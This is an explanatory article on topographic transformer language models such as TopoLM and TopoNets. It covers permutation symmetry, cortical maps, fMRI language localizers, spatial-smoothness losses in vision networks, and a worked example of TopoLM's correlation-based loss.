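# Topographic Transformer Language Models with Spatial Smoothness Objectives

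## Units, sheets and maps in cortex and in transformers

A topographic language model is a transformer language model whose internal units have positions on a two-dimensional sheet and are trained so that nearby units respond alike. The design copies a feature of the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, where neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things. Ordinary language models have no such layout. The main topographic models so far are Topoformer, TopoLM, TopoNets and Topo-Omni. Their builders want to explain how the brain's language areas develop their layout, and some also hope that a network with a spatial layout will be easier to interpret.

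### What a unit is

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands long in large ones. It then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, which may number from 12 to 96 or more, and converts the final vector into probabilities. Each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer, which most papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

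Attention moves information between tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table": to predict "are" after "cabinet", a model needs to know that the subject, several words back, was plural. An attention head handles this by computing three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ up to that point, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

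$$\mathbf{a}_i = W^O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the matrix $W^O$ maps the result back to the model's standard vector length. A layer runs several heads in parallel and sums their outputs.

The MLP works on one token at a time:

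$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = W_2\,\phi(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the token's vector into a longer hidden vector, the nonlinear function $\phi$ transforms each entry of that vector separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. In the original transformer, the token's vector had 512 entries and the hidden vector had 2,048.

Each of the two layers adds its output to a running total instead of overwriting its input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and every later layer takes its input from that sum.

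A unit is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, the model's counterpart of a neuron. A transformer block contains several vectors, so anyone building a topographic model has to choose which to lay out on a sheet. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) uses the output of each attention layer and each MLP just before it joins the residual stream, and lays out each output's 784 units on a 28-by-28 grid. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) uses the queries, keys, values and outputs inside the attention layer.

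### Why the order of units means nothing

In an ordinary transformer layer, unit 3 is no more closely related to unit 4 than to unit 1,700. This is easy to prove for the hidden units of an MLP. Each hidden unit $j$ has incoming weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, a bias $b_j$ and outgoing weights $\mathbf{a}_j$, and it contributes one term, $\mathbf{a}_j\,\phi(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)$, to the layer's output. The output is the sum of these terms, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. Because the order of terms does not affect a sum, swapping two units along with their weights and biases leaves the layer's function unchanged.

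Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write the same fact with a permutation matrix $P$, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$, $\mathbf{b}_1$ by $P\mathbf{b}_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$. Because $\phi$ treats every entry separately, reordering before it or after it comes to the same thing, and the two permutations cancel:

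$$W_2P^\top\phi\big(P(W_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1)\big) = W_2P^\top P\,\phi(W_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1) = W_2\,\phi(W_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1)$$

A layer with 2,048 hidden units has about $10^{5894}$ equivalent orderings, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* that each MLP can be reordered independently. Merging two separately trained models by averaging their weights therefore works better if their units are matched first, because nothing in training makes the two orderings agree.

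The vectors that layers add to the residual stream are slightly different because all layers share the stream's coordinates, so a reordering has to apply to the whole model at once. Once the normalisation steps are in a suitable form, one can also rotate the entire stream, mixing its coordinates, and compensate in the weights of every layer that reads from or writes to it. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the stream having no "privileged basis". The choice of axes is therefore partly arbitrary, as well as their order. A spatial smoothness loss removes the freedom to rotate the stream, since it compares individual coordinates and a rotation would change the comparison.

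A unit's position on a sheet is an assigned label. Before training, Rathi and colleagues randomly assigned positions to the units in each layer. They then relied on the loss to make the units' responses fit those positions.

### Cortical maps and the cost of wiring

In the primary visual cortex of cats and many other mammals, neurons respond to edges at particular orientations. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel pushed an electrode straight down through a cat's visual cortex, they found neurons with similar preferred orientations all the way. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reviews later work, using denser sampling and optical imaging, which showed that the preferred orientation also changes smoothly across the surface, turning around central points called pinwheels. Further along the visual pathway, the layout follows object categories, with some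 patches of cortex responding most strongly to faces and others to scenes.

In *Maps in the Brain*, Chklovskii and Koulakov (2004) explain why the brain has maps with a thought experiment that closely parallels the permutation argument. If the neurons in a piece of cortex containing a map were scrambled with every connection kept intact, the circuit would do the same thing (leaving aside chemical messengers that diffuse through the tissue), but the length of its wiring would change. Nerve fibres take up volume, use energy, and delay and weaken signals, and all of these effects grow with distance. Among functionally equivalent layouts, natural selection should therefore favour the one with the shortest connections. A transformer on a computer has no such penalty for distance, so no ordering of its units is favoured over another.

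This argument brings connected neurons together, so it groups neurons with similar responses only if such neurons connect mainly to each other. A small model by the same two researchers shows how the best layout depends on the connections each neuron needs. Some neurons in visual cortex respond mainly to the left eye and some to the right. If the two kinds are equally common and each neuron needs four connections to neurons of its own eye and four to neurons of the other, a "salt and pepper" mixture without clusters gives the shortest wiring. If each neuron instead needs five connections to its own kind and three to the other, stripes of same-eye neurons give the shortest wiring. With the same five and three but fewer left-eye neurons, patches do. In larger simulations, the switch from stripes to patches comes when one eye's share of the neurons drops below 40%, which agrees with the pattern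 in macaques. Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001), in *Orientation preference patterns in mammalian visual cortex*, showed that pinwheels can also shorten connections, though again only under some connection rules.

Some evidence doesn't fit the hypothesis that cortical layout minimises wire length. Mice have neurons tuned to orientation but no smooth orientation map. *Development and matching of binocular orientation preference in mouse V1* contrasts their salt-and-pepper arrangement with the cat's pinwheels. Different connection rules might explain the difference, but this is hard to check because data on connections are scarce. According to *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture*, simulations that minimise wire length completely end in stripes or perfectly regular crystals, while simulations stopped partway look much more like real cortex. Brains also have many long connections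 that strict minimisation would remove, as *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* stresses. Wire length is probably one of several factors that shape cortical layout.

Topographic language models are trained with a spatial smoothness loss, which rewards neighbouring units for behaving alike. Rathi and colleagues describe this loss as an easily computed proxy for wiring length. If such a model develops brain-like clusters, that is evidence that pressure towards smoothness, together with learning to predict text, is enough to produce them. It would not explain where the brain's own smoothness comes from.

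### Contrasts, localizers and the language network

Most of what we know about the layout of language in the brain comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen and gives one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue often about 2 mm on a side. Each value reflects the combined activity of many neurons, so fMRI detects a preference only where enough neurons that share it are close together.

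To find out what a voxel responds to, researchers use a contrast, which compares responses to two sets of stimuli that differ, as far as possible, only in the property of interest. The standard contrast for language compares sentences with lists of pronounceable non-words. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a participant in the scanner reads "THE SPEECH THAT THE POLITICIAN PREPARED WAS TOO LONG FOR THE MEETING", one word at a time, and at other moments a string that begins "LAS TUPING CUSARISTS FICK". Both involve looking at letters and sounding out syllables, so the comparison cancels those responses and leaves the response to retrieving words and combining them into meanings. A voxel's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to one side of the contrast than to the other. It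 is usually measured as a t-value, the difference between the two average responses divided by the standard error of that difference.

A functional localizer is a contrast that many laboratories use in the same form to find the same region. Researchers run it separately on each person because functional areas vary slightly in location between brains. Tuckute and colleagues, for example, search within broad zones where language responses usually occur and keep the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values in each zone. For language, the localizer picks out frontal and temporal areas, in the left hemisphere in most people, that together form the language network. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) scanned 52 people with six versions of the task, from passive reading to judging the emotional tone of a sentence. The sentences-versus-non-words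 contrast identified the same voxels in a given person whatever the task, though their locations differed between people.

The same localizer works on a language model with hardly any change. Rathi and colleagues fed their model 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words, ran a t-test on every unit, and kept the units that responded significantly more strongly to sentences. The model has 24 layers of 784 units, which makes 18,816 tests. Roughly 940 units would pass a plain 5% threshold by chance, so they also corrected for the number of tests. This method doesn't require the units to be arranged on a sheet. An ordinary transformer also has language-selective units, but they can't form clusters because its units have no spatial layout.

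### Clustered responses and localized capabilities

Do clusters emerge that correspond to something meaningful in language, beyond the general smoothness that training imposes? If so, do they resemble the clusters in human brains? How much does the layout reduce performance and add computation? And does a cluster contain a capability, so that disabling one region of the sheet could remove, say, a dangerous skill from the model?

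The claim that units responding to French are adjacent is easy to confuse with the claim that the ability to understand French depends only on those units. The first is about the units' positions and responses, while the second is about what happens when they stop working. Because of permutation symmetry, the hidden units of an MLP in an ordinary transformer can be sorted by how selective they are for French without changing what the model computes. Sorting puts the French-selective units side by side, but disabling them does the same damage as before. Shuffling the hidden units of a topographic model removes the clusters and also leaves every dependence in place.

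So a spatial loss can help with removal only if it changes what the units compute as well as where they sit. It might concentrate some work in a few units that would otherwise be spread over many. But it might also make removal less effective, because neighbours that behave alike may duplicate each other, so removing some of them would matter less.

Selectivity is also weak evidence of dependence because a t-value can be large when the difference between two responses is small but consistent. Binhuraib and colleagues found strongly significant selectivity in Topoformer for contrasts such as animate against inanimate meanings, although average activity across the units was very similar for both categories. Disabling the "animate" units of such a model could easily harm its handling of inanimate things as well. Similarly, *The Extended Language Network* discusses brain areas that respond to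 language but whose contribution to it is not yet established.

Part of the evidence that a capability depends on a particular brain region comes from injury. Tuckute and colleagues recall that the contrast between faces and objects became a localizer partly because brain damage can impair face recognition and spare object recognition, or the reverse. They also recall that language problems after brain damage had linked language to the frontal and temporal areas long before brain scanning. The equivalent test for a model is ablation, in which researchers disable the units in a cluster, measure the capability in question along with others that should survive, and compare the damage with the effect of disabling the same number of units elsewhere. Even a clean result would show only that the capability is localized. Removing it is harder, since further training might restore it using the remaining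 units.

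## Spatial losses in vision networks and the changes language models required

Topographic language models developed from models of visual cortex, which researchers had already mapped in detail. The main features to reproduce were the orientation maps of primary visual cortex (V1) and the category patches in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys and the ventral temporal cortex (VTC) of humans. From about 2019, several groups tried to reproduce these features in networks trained to recognise images. They disagreed about whether to constrain the units' responses, connections or weights.

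Most of these networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides each filter, a small set of weights, across the image. Each filter therefore produces a grid of units that detect the same feature in different places, and every unit has a position in the image.

### Constraining responses

The oldest of these models is the topographic deep artificial neural network, or TDANN. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) reported that its maps of selectivity for faces over objects resembled those in monkey IT, and Hyodong Lee and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2020. Their spatial loss compares correlation with distance for every pair of units in a layer. If $r_i$ is the correlation between the responses of pair $i$, $d_i$ is their distance on the sheet and $n$ is the number of pairs, the loss is

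$$SL_{\mathrm{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i - D_i|, \qquad D_i = \frac{1}{d_i+1}$$

Keller, Gao and Welling (2021), in *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, rebuilt the model with this kind of loss on two late layers. They found that it worked as well with units on an even grid as with the original's random positions.

Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, extended the method to every convolutional layer except the first, and had to change the loss to do so. On a small sheet where all pairs lie between 0.1 and 0.3 units apart, $D_i$ only ranges from 0.91 to 0.77, so the loss above demands nearly identical responses from the whole layer. Their replacement requires only that closer pairs correlate more strongly than distant ones:

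$$SL_{\mathrm{rel}} = 1 - \mathrm{Corr}(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{D})$$

TopoLM later adapted this relative version to language.

Convolution also made it hard to choose positions for units. The units of one filter share weights, so a change that makes one unit agree with its neighbours also alters units all over the sheet. Margalit and colleagues therefore started from a trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and placed each unit according to the part of the image it responds to. They swapped pairs of nearby units many thousands of times, undoing any swap that made neighbours respond less alike to striped patterns. They then froze the positions, reset the weights to random values and retrained the network with the spatial loss.

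The fourth layer of the retrained network developed an orientation map about as smooth as macaque V1's, scoring 0.64 to 0.83 over five training runs, compared with 0.68 in the monkey. It had fewer pinwheels than macaque V1, with 2.0 to 2.3 per unit of area compared with about 3.1. The category-selective patches in the ninth layer matched those in human VTC in number and size, but the model also had patches for objects, which VTC lacks. It also had a large central scene patch with face patches on either side, an arrangement not found in the brain. The non-topographic control had no patches.

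The layout reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 48.5% for the control to 43.9%. Both scores are low for a ResNet-18 because the networks learned without labels. They used SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to represent two altered copies of a picture alike, and only a simple classifier added afterwards learned the categories. Margalit and colleagues consider self-supervised training essential because the same spatial loss produced no category patches in networks trained directly on labels. This may be specific to TDANN, since the two models described next did form such patches when trained on labels.

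Researchers continue to build on TDANN. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained topographic versions of spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, in *TDSNNs*. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes using TDANNs to guide electrical stimulation in monkeys.

### Constraining connections and weights

Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, objected that TDANN imposes correlated neighbours instead of deriving them, and put a price on connections. Their Interactive Topographic Network (ITN) places three layers of 32-by-32 sheets on top of an ordinary image network. For a connection of weight $W_{ij}$ between units a distance $D_{ij}$ apart, the training loss includes

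$$L_w = \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^2\,\frac{W_{ij}^2}{1+W_{ij}^2}$$

The fraction approaches 1 for strong connections, so the penalty is far larger for a long connection than for a short one but grows little if the connection gets even stronger. The trained network had clusters selective for faces, objects and scenes, and it correctly classified 86.4% of faces, 81.8% of objects and 65.9% of scenes. Those scores come from a purpose-built dataset with 100 categories each of faces, objects and scenes, so they can't be compared with ImageNet results and don't measure how much the layout reduced accuracy.

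To the researchers' surprise, the wiring cost produced little layout by itself. Clear clusters appeared once they also imposed biological limits on the signs of connections, in particular that connections from one layer to the next had to be excitatory. Margalit and colleagues tested the opposite direction and found that in TDANN, which has no wiring cost, stronger smoothing within layers shortened the estimated wiring needed between them. So smoothness seems to bring shorter wiring, but the reverse doesn't reliably hold. This weakens the case for treating a smoothness loss as a stand-in for wiring length, as Rathi and colleagues do in TopoLM.

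Blauch and colleagues also disabled the 20% of the ITN's last-layer units around the peak of face selectivity. This damaged face recognition most, but it significantly damaged object and scene recognition too. The pattern was similar when they disabled the most face-selective 20% of units regardless of location, so the face cluster's irregular edges can't fully explain the damage to object and scene recognition.

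Qian and colleagues (2024) connected units to their neighbours within the same layer instead of adding a spatial term to the loss. They concluded that these local lateral connections are enough to produce cortex-like maps. However, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) report in *TopoNets* that one version's accuracy on ImageNet dropped 41% from the baseline.

In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) built All-TNN, an "all-topographic" network that gives each unit its own weights, rather than sharing them as convolution does, and penalises differences between the weights of adjacent units. Its first layer developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels, and its last layer developed clusters for faces, places and tools. An identical network without the penalty had salt-and-pepper maps. On a set of 565 everyday categories, a convolutional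 network scored 43.2%, the network with separate weights and no penalty 36.9%, and the All-TNNs between 34.5% and 36.0%. Most of the loss therefore came from giving up shared weights, while smoothing lowered the score by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

Lu and colleagues smoothed weights because neighbouring units with similar weights must detect similar features. Units with correlated responses, however, may detect different things that often appear together, such as a keyboard and a screen. The language models also differ in whether the loss acts on activations, as in TopoLM, or on weights, as in TopoNets.

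Smoothing also affected how much accuracy the All-TNNs lost when units were disabled. In the version with medium smoothing, disabling the quarter of units in the most varied regions cut accuracy from 35.9% to 10.2%, while disabling the same number in the most uniform regions cut it only to 29.1%. Duplication among neighbouring units would explain the difference, but it may not be the only reason, because the uniform regions also process the less informative parts of the image.

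### Rearranging a finished network or training a new one

Researchers can also fit a map to a trained network without changing the network. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, recorded the activations of a late, 4,096-unit layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, in response to 50,000 photographs. They then fitted a self-organizing map, a 20-by-20 grid in which each point stores a pattern of activation. For each photograph, the algorithm finds the grid point whose stored pattern is closest to the photograph's activations, then shifts the patterns of that point and its neighbours towards those activations. After many rounds, nearby grid points match similar images.

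Like human visual cortex, the finished map had large zones for animate and inanimate things and for big and small objects. It also had smaller regions selective for faces and scenes. The animacy and size zones didn't appear when Doshi and Konkle mapped an untrained network or raw pixels, so they reflect what AlexNet had learned. The mapping didn't reduce AlexNet's accuracy because it left the network's weights unchanged.

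For the same reason, such a map can't give a network any new properties. Deb and colleagues make this point about all "post-hoc" methods, and effective dimensionality illustrates it. This number measures how many independent directions a layer's responses vary in:

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the units' covariance matrix $C$, and each is the variance along one principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions, ED equals $k$. Reordering the units with a permutation matrix $P$ changes $C$ to $PCP^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues, so ED stays the same.

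Training with a spatial loss changes a network's weights, and therefore its representations, because each update follows the combined gradient of the task and spatial losses. In Margalit and colleagues' self-supervised networks, effective dimensionality (ED) in the layer resembling ventral temporal cortex (VTC) was 27.8 without the spatial loss and 13.2 with it, compared with 16.7 in human VTC. In the vision models that Deb and colleagues tested, smoother networks had lower ED (a correlation of −0.85), but accuracy was not significantly related to ED.

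Whether the new representation is more like the brain's depends on how the two are compared. TDANN matched the brain better than networks without a spatial loss when Margalit and colleagues paired single units with single fMRI voxels. The spatial loss made no difference when they used the more common method of predicting brain responses from weighted combinations of many units.

### What TopoNets gained and lost

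Deb and colleagues tried to reduce the drop in accuracy. Their TopoLoss compares a layer's sheet of weights with a blurred copy of that sheet, and they first tested it on a ResNet-18 trained with ImageNet labels. With the loss on all 19 convolutional layers inside the network's blocks, accuracy fell by 7%. TDANN has spatial terms in only eight places, so they also trained a model with TopoLoss in similar places, and its accuracy fell by 3%.

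The main text of the paper puts TDANN's drop in accuracy at 6%, and the appendix puts it at 5%. The lower figure fits Margalit and colleagues' own results, which show a drop of 4.6 points, so TopoLoss probably reduced accuracy by about two points less than TDANN did. Some of that difference may be due to training, since TopoNets learn from labels and TDANN does not. A larger network can also make up for the lost accuracy. With light smoothing, a ResNet-50 was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18 and about as smooth as earlier topographic models.

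Deb and colleagues then tested the networks on Brain-Score, a platform that measures how well a model's activations match recordings from monkeys and humans. The parameter $\tau$ sets the strength of TopoLoss, and the baseline is the same ResNet-18 without TopoLoss.

| Model | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no spatial loss | 0.691 | 0.304 | 0.235 | 0.595 |
| TopoNet, τ = 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.199 | 0.230 | 0.633 |
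| TopoNet, τ = 1 | 0.656 | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.533 |
| TopoNet, τ = 5* | 0.726 | 0.183 | 0.278 | 0.572 |
| TopoNet, τ = 10 | 0.712 | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.572 |
| TopoNet, τ = 20 | 0.699 | 0.261 | 0.352 | 0.475 |
| TopoNet, τ = 50 | 0.667 | 0.266 | 0.355 | 0.537 |
| TDANN | 0.693 | 0.178 | 0.279 | 0.426 |

*The paper labels this row 0.5 as well; its place in the list suggests 5.

The baseline beats TDANN and five of the six TopoNets in IT, and no topographic model beats it in V2. Smoothing helps most clearly in V4, an intermediate visual area, where the score rises steadily with $\tau$. The main text compares only TDANN and the $\tau = 10$ TopoNet, whose smoothness is closest to TDANN's, and the TopoNet scores higher in all four areas. But it is also the only topographic model whose average over the four areas (0.470) exceeds the baseline's (0.456). The scores for V2, V4 and IT rest on two benchmarks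 each, so small differences mean little.

Deb and colleagues conclude that topography makes representations more brain-like. In their table, the comparison with the baseline supports this for V4 but not for IT, the area whose category patches these models were built to explain.

### What did not carry over to language

In TDANN, a unit's position in the image determined roughly where it went on the sheet, and anatomy determined the sheet's size. The V1-like layer covers 13 square centimetres, the size of the part of human V1 that handles the central seven degrees of vision. Units in a transformer language model have no position in an image, and nothing comparable determines the size or arrangement of their sheet.

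Shared weights, however, are no longer a problem in transformers. A transformer reuses its weights at every token, much as a convolution reuses a filter across an image, but each unit has one position on the sheet for all tokens. TopoNets likewise give each convolutional filter one position, which is why TopoLoss works on both kinds of network.

Image positions also keep maps consistent from one brain to the next. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025), in *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision*, added a wiring cost between the ITN's sheets and an earlier stage laid out like the visual field. People look straight at faces, while scenes usually fill the visual field, so face and scene clusters formed at opposite ends of the sheet in every training run, as they do in human VTC. Without this link to the visual field, clusters still formed, but their locations varied between runs. Language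 models have no such link, so a cluster's location on the sheet is probably arbitrary, and averaging several models' maps position by position would blur them.

Attention also complicates spatial layout because each head compares queries and keys using only its own coordinates, so neighbouring units on a sheet may belong to different heads and take part in separate comparisons. Within a head, the axes are arbitrary. In the basic form of attention, rotating all queries and keys by the same matrix $R$ leaves their dot products unchanged, because $(R\mathbf{q})\cdot(R\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}$. A designer can use a single head, give each head its own sheet, or lay out the attention layer's output after $W^O$ has mixed the heads, as TopoLM does. Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss to the first matrix of each MLP instead of to attention, arguing that MLPs store lasting knowledge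 while attention patterns change with every input.

All layers of a transformer share the residual stream's coordinates, so a topographic model can use one spatial arrangement for every layer or a different one for each. ResNets also add each block's output to a running total, but the number of channels changes every few blocks, so no set of coordinates lasts long. If each transformer layer has its own random arrangement, two coordinates can be neighbours on one layer's sheet and far apart on the next. If all layers share an arrangement, a cluster may reappear in layer after layer simply because the layers write related information to the same entries, and counting each appearance as a separate finding would be wrong. This choice doesn't arise in TopoNets, because the hidden units of an MLP belong to a single layer.

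The most serious difference is that language models have no map to aim for. Margalit and colleagues could tune the weight of their spatial loss against the brain, and found that pinwheel density and the number of category patches both came closest to real cortex at a weight of 0.25. A good map also makes it possible to see where models fail. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* (Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports a gradient on the side of the left visual cortex that runs through areas for bodies, hands, tools and other objects that people handle. Cortinovis reports in a doctoral thesis that topographic models consistently fail to reproduce this action-based layout, although they capture aspects of the layout by animacy and shape on the underside of the brain.

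Few such checks exist for language, because researchers can't map it with electrodes in monkeys. Deb and colleagues note that relatively little is known about the layout of human language cortex, apart from some evidence that different parts respond to shorter or longer stretches of speech. Stronger smoothing generally produces larger clusters, but nobody knows how many patches a human brain has for verbs, for example, or how large they are.

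## The activation-correlation loss of TopoLM

TopoLM, which Rathi and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, applies TDANN's relative loss to text. In EPFL's *A new AI language model that mimics the organization of the brain* (2025), Martin Schrimpf, who heads the laboratory that developed TopoLM, describes the change to an ordinary language model as relatively small. The change is an extra term in the training loss. Positions on the sheet are used only in this term, so deleting them after training would not change the model's next-token probabilities.

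### From activations to a loss

TopoLM is based on GPT-2 small, a 12-block transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 entries, which don't fill a square grid, so Rathi and colleagues widened them to 784, or 28 × 28. The output of each of the 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs has its own sheet, for a total of 24, but the longer hidden vector inside each MLP has no sheet.

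During training, the model processes a batch of text and every unit produces a series of activations. For two units $i$ and $j$ on the same sheet, the Pearson correlation of their activations is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_{i,t}-\bar a_i)(a_{j,t}-\bar a_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{i,t}-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{j,t}-\bar a_j)^2}}$$

where $t$ runs over the inputs in the batch and $\bar a_i$ is unit $i$'s average activation. The result is 1 if the two units rise and fall together, 0 if their activations have no linear relation, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread removes differences in strength, so a faint unit can correlate perfectly with a loud one. The sign does matter. If one unit rises for verbs and another falls for verbs by the same amount, they carry the same information, but the formula rates them as opposites.

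TopoLM measures the distance between two units as the larger of their horizontal and vertical offsets, so a unit away from the edge has eight nearest neighbours, including the diagonal ones. The loss uses the inverse of this distance, which gives close pairs high values. The paper's text has only "inverse distances", while its diagram shows $1/(\text{distance}+1)$. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) give the second formula explicitly for Topo-Omni, a later model from the same laboratory. Its value drops from 0.50 to 0.33 between distances 1 and 2, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 between distances 9 and 10. The loss is therefore much more sensitive to how similarity changes over the first few steps than over the last few.

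Listing the correlations and inverse distances for all pairs gives two vectors, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{d}$. The spatial loss is TDANN's relative loss, halved to keep it between 0 and 1:

$$SL = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{d})\big)$$

The loss therefore uses Pearson's formula twice, once to compare two units across pieces of text and once to compare similarity with closeness across pairs of units. The loss is 0 if similarity falls off with distance in exact proportion to $\mathbf{d}$, 0.5 if similarity and distance have no linear relation, and 1 if the relation is perfectly reversed.

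### Three units in a row

Suppose a sheet has only three units, 1, 2 and 3, in a row. Neighboring units are one step apart, and units 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so the inverse distances for the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 3) are $\mathbf{d} = (1, 1, 0.5)$.

If the correlations for the same pairs are $(0.8, 0.8, 0.4)$, the two adjacent pairs are equally similar and the distant pair is less similar. The two vectors correlate perfectly, so the loss is 0.

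Now let units 2 and 3 exchange places. The correlations, in order of position, become $(0.4, 0.8, 0.8)$, because the least similar pair is now adjacent and one of the most similar pairs sits at the two ends. Subtracting each vector's average leaves $(-0.267, 0.133, 0.133)$ for the correlations and $(0.167, 0.167, -0.333)$ for the inverse distances. Their correlation is

$$\frac{-0.0667}{0.327 \times 0.408} = -0.5$$

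and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+0.5) = 0.75$.

With correlations of $(0.10, 0.10, 0.04)$, the loss is again 0, although the units are now only weakly correlated. The table also gives TDANN's older absolute loss for the same three cases, with $1/(\text{distance}+1)$ as the target. TopoLM's loss is the same here with either version of inverse distance, because there are only two different distances.

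| Correlations (12, 23, 13) | Neighbours | TopoLM's loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.4) | Strongly alike, right order | 0 | 0.22 |
| (0.4, 0.8, 0.8) | Strongly alike, wrong order | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| (0.10, 0.10, 0.04) | Barely alike, right order | 0 | 0.36 |

The absolute loss is highest for the weakly correlated row, even though that row's order is right, whereas TopoLM's loss penalises only the wrong order. TopoLM's loss depends on the pattern of the correlations rather than their strength, so adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves it unchanged. A low spatial loss therefore doesn't show that neighbouring units are very alike, and measuring that takes a separate statistic.

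In a real layer, the loss probably still favours stronger similarity. Across thousands of pairs of units, similarity will vary partly for reasons unrelated to position. A strong spatial pattern would stand out from that variation more than a faint one, and so give a higher correlation with $\mathbf{d}$. This follows from the formula, but how much it matters in TopoLM is an open question.

Correlations also constrain each other. If units 1 and 2 correlate at 0.8 and so do units 2 and 3, then units 1 and 3 must correlate at 0.28 or higher. Where neighbours are strongly correlated, correlation therefore has to fade gradually across the sheet, which is one reason this kind of training produces smooth maps rather than isolated pairs of similar units.

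Units in TopoLM have fixed positions, so they can't change places as they did in the example, but their responses can move between positions. Each unit's activation is a weighted sum of values inside its layer, and the weights are that unit's row of the layer's last matrix ($W^O$ for attention, $W_2$ for an MLP). Units 2 and 3 could therefore exchange responses by exchanging rows.

### Neighbourhoods and the training run

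For each batch, Rathi and colleagues compare units only within five random neighbourhoods in each layer, rather than across all 306,936 pairs in the 784-unit sheet. A neighbourhood of radius 5 is a square of 11 by 11 units with 7,260 pairs, of which 420 are immediate neighbours. The loss for the layer is the average over the five squares, which together contain at most 12% of the layer's pairs. The squares are in different places each time, so training eventually covers the whole sheet.

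TopoLM and TDANN both compute their spatial loss within neighbourhoods, although Rathi and colleagues describe TDANN as computing its loss over entire layers and present TopoLM's approach as a departure. Margalit and colleagues based TDANN's neighbourhood widths on the reach of sideways connections in macaque cortex, scaled up for humans. Rathi and colleagues chose TopoLM's radius through a search over settings rather than from anatomy, and found that the size and number of neighbourhoods had little effect on performance or clustering.

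Restricting the loss to local neighbourhoods changes what it can penalise. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, distinguish global spatial losses, which compare all pairs of units, from local ones. A global loss penalises similar units that are far apart, so it discourages a layer from having several separate clusters with the same preference. In TopoLM, two units more than ten steps apart never appear in the same neighbourhood. A 28-by-28 sheet can therefore have one verb cluster on the left and another on the right without being penalised for the distance between them. That suits a model of the human language network, which consists of several separate areas.

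Truong and Hasson also object that successful training under a global loss requires localized clusters, so finding them is not an interesting result. They limited their own losses to immediate neighbours for this reason. TopoLM falls between a global loss and theirs, because within each 11-by-11 square its loss still favours high similarity for close pairs and lower similarity for distant ones. By their reasoning, patchy activity on TopoLM's sheets is not a discovery in itself. The linguistic distinctions that the patches follow are more informative, since the loss contains no information about nouns, verbs or sentences.

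The full training loss adds the spatial losses of all 24 layers to the ordinary language-modelling loss:

$$\ell = TL + \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, SL_k, \qquad \alpha_k = 2.5$$

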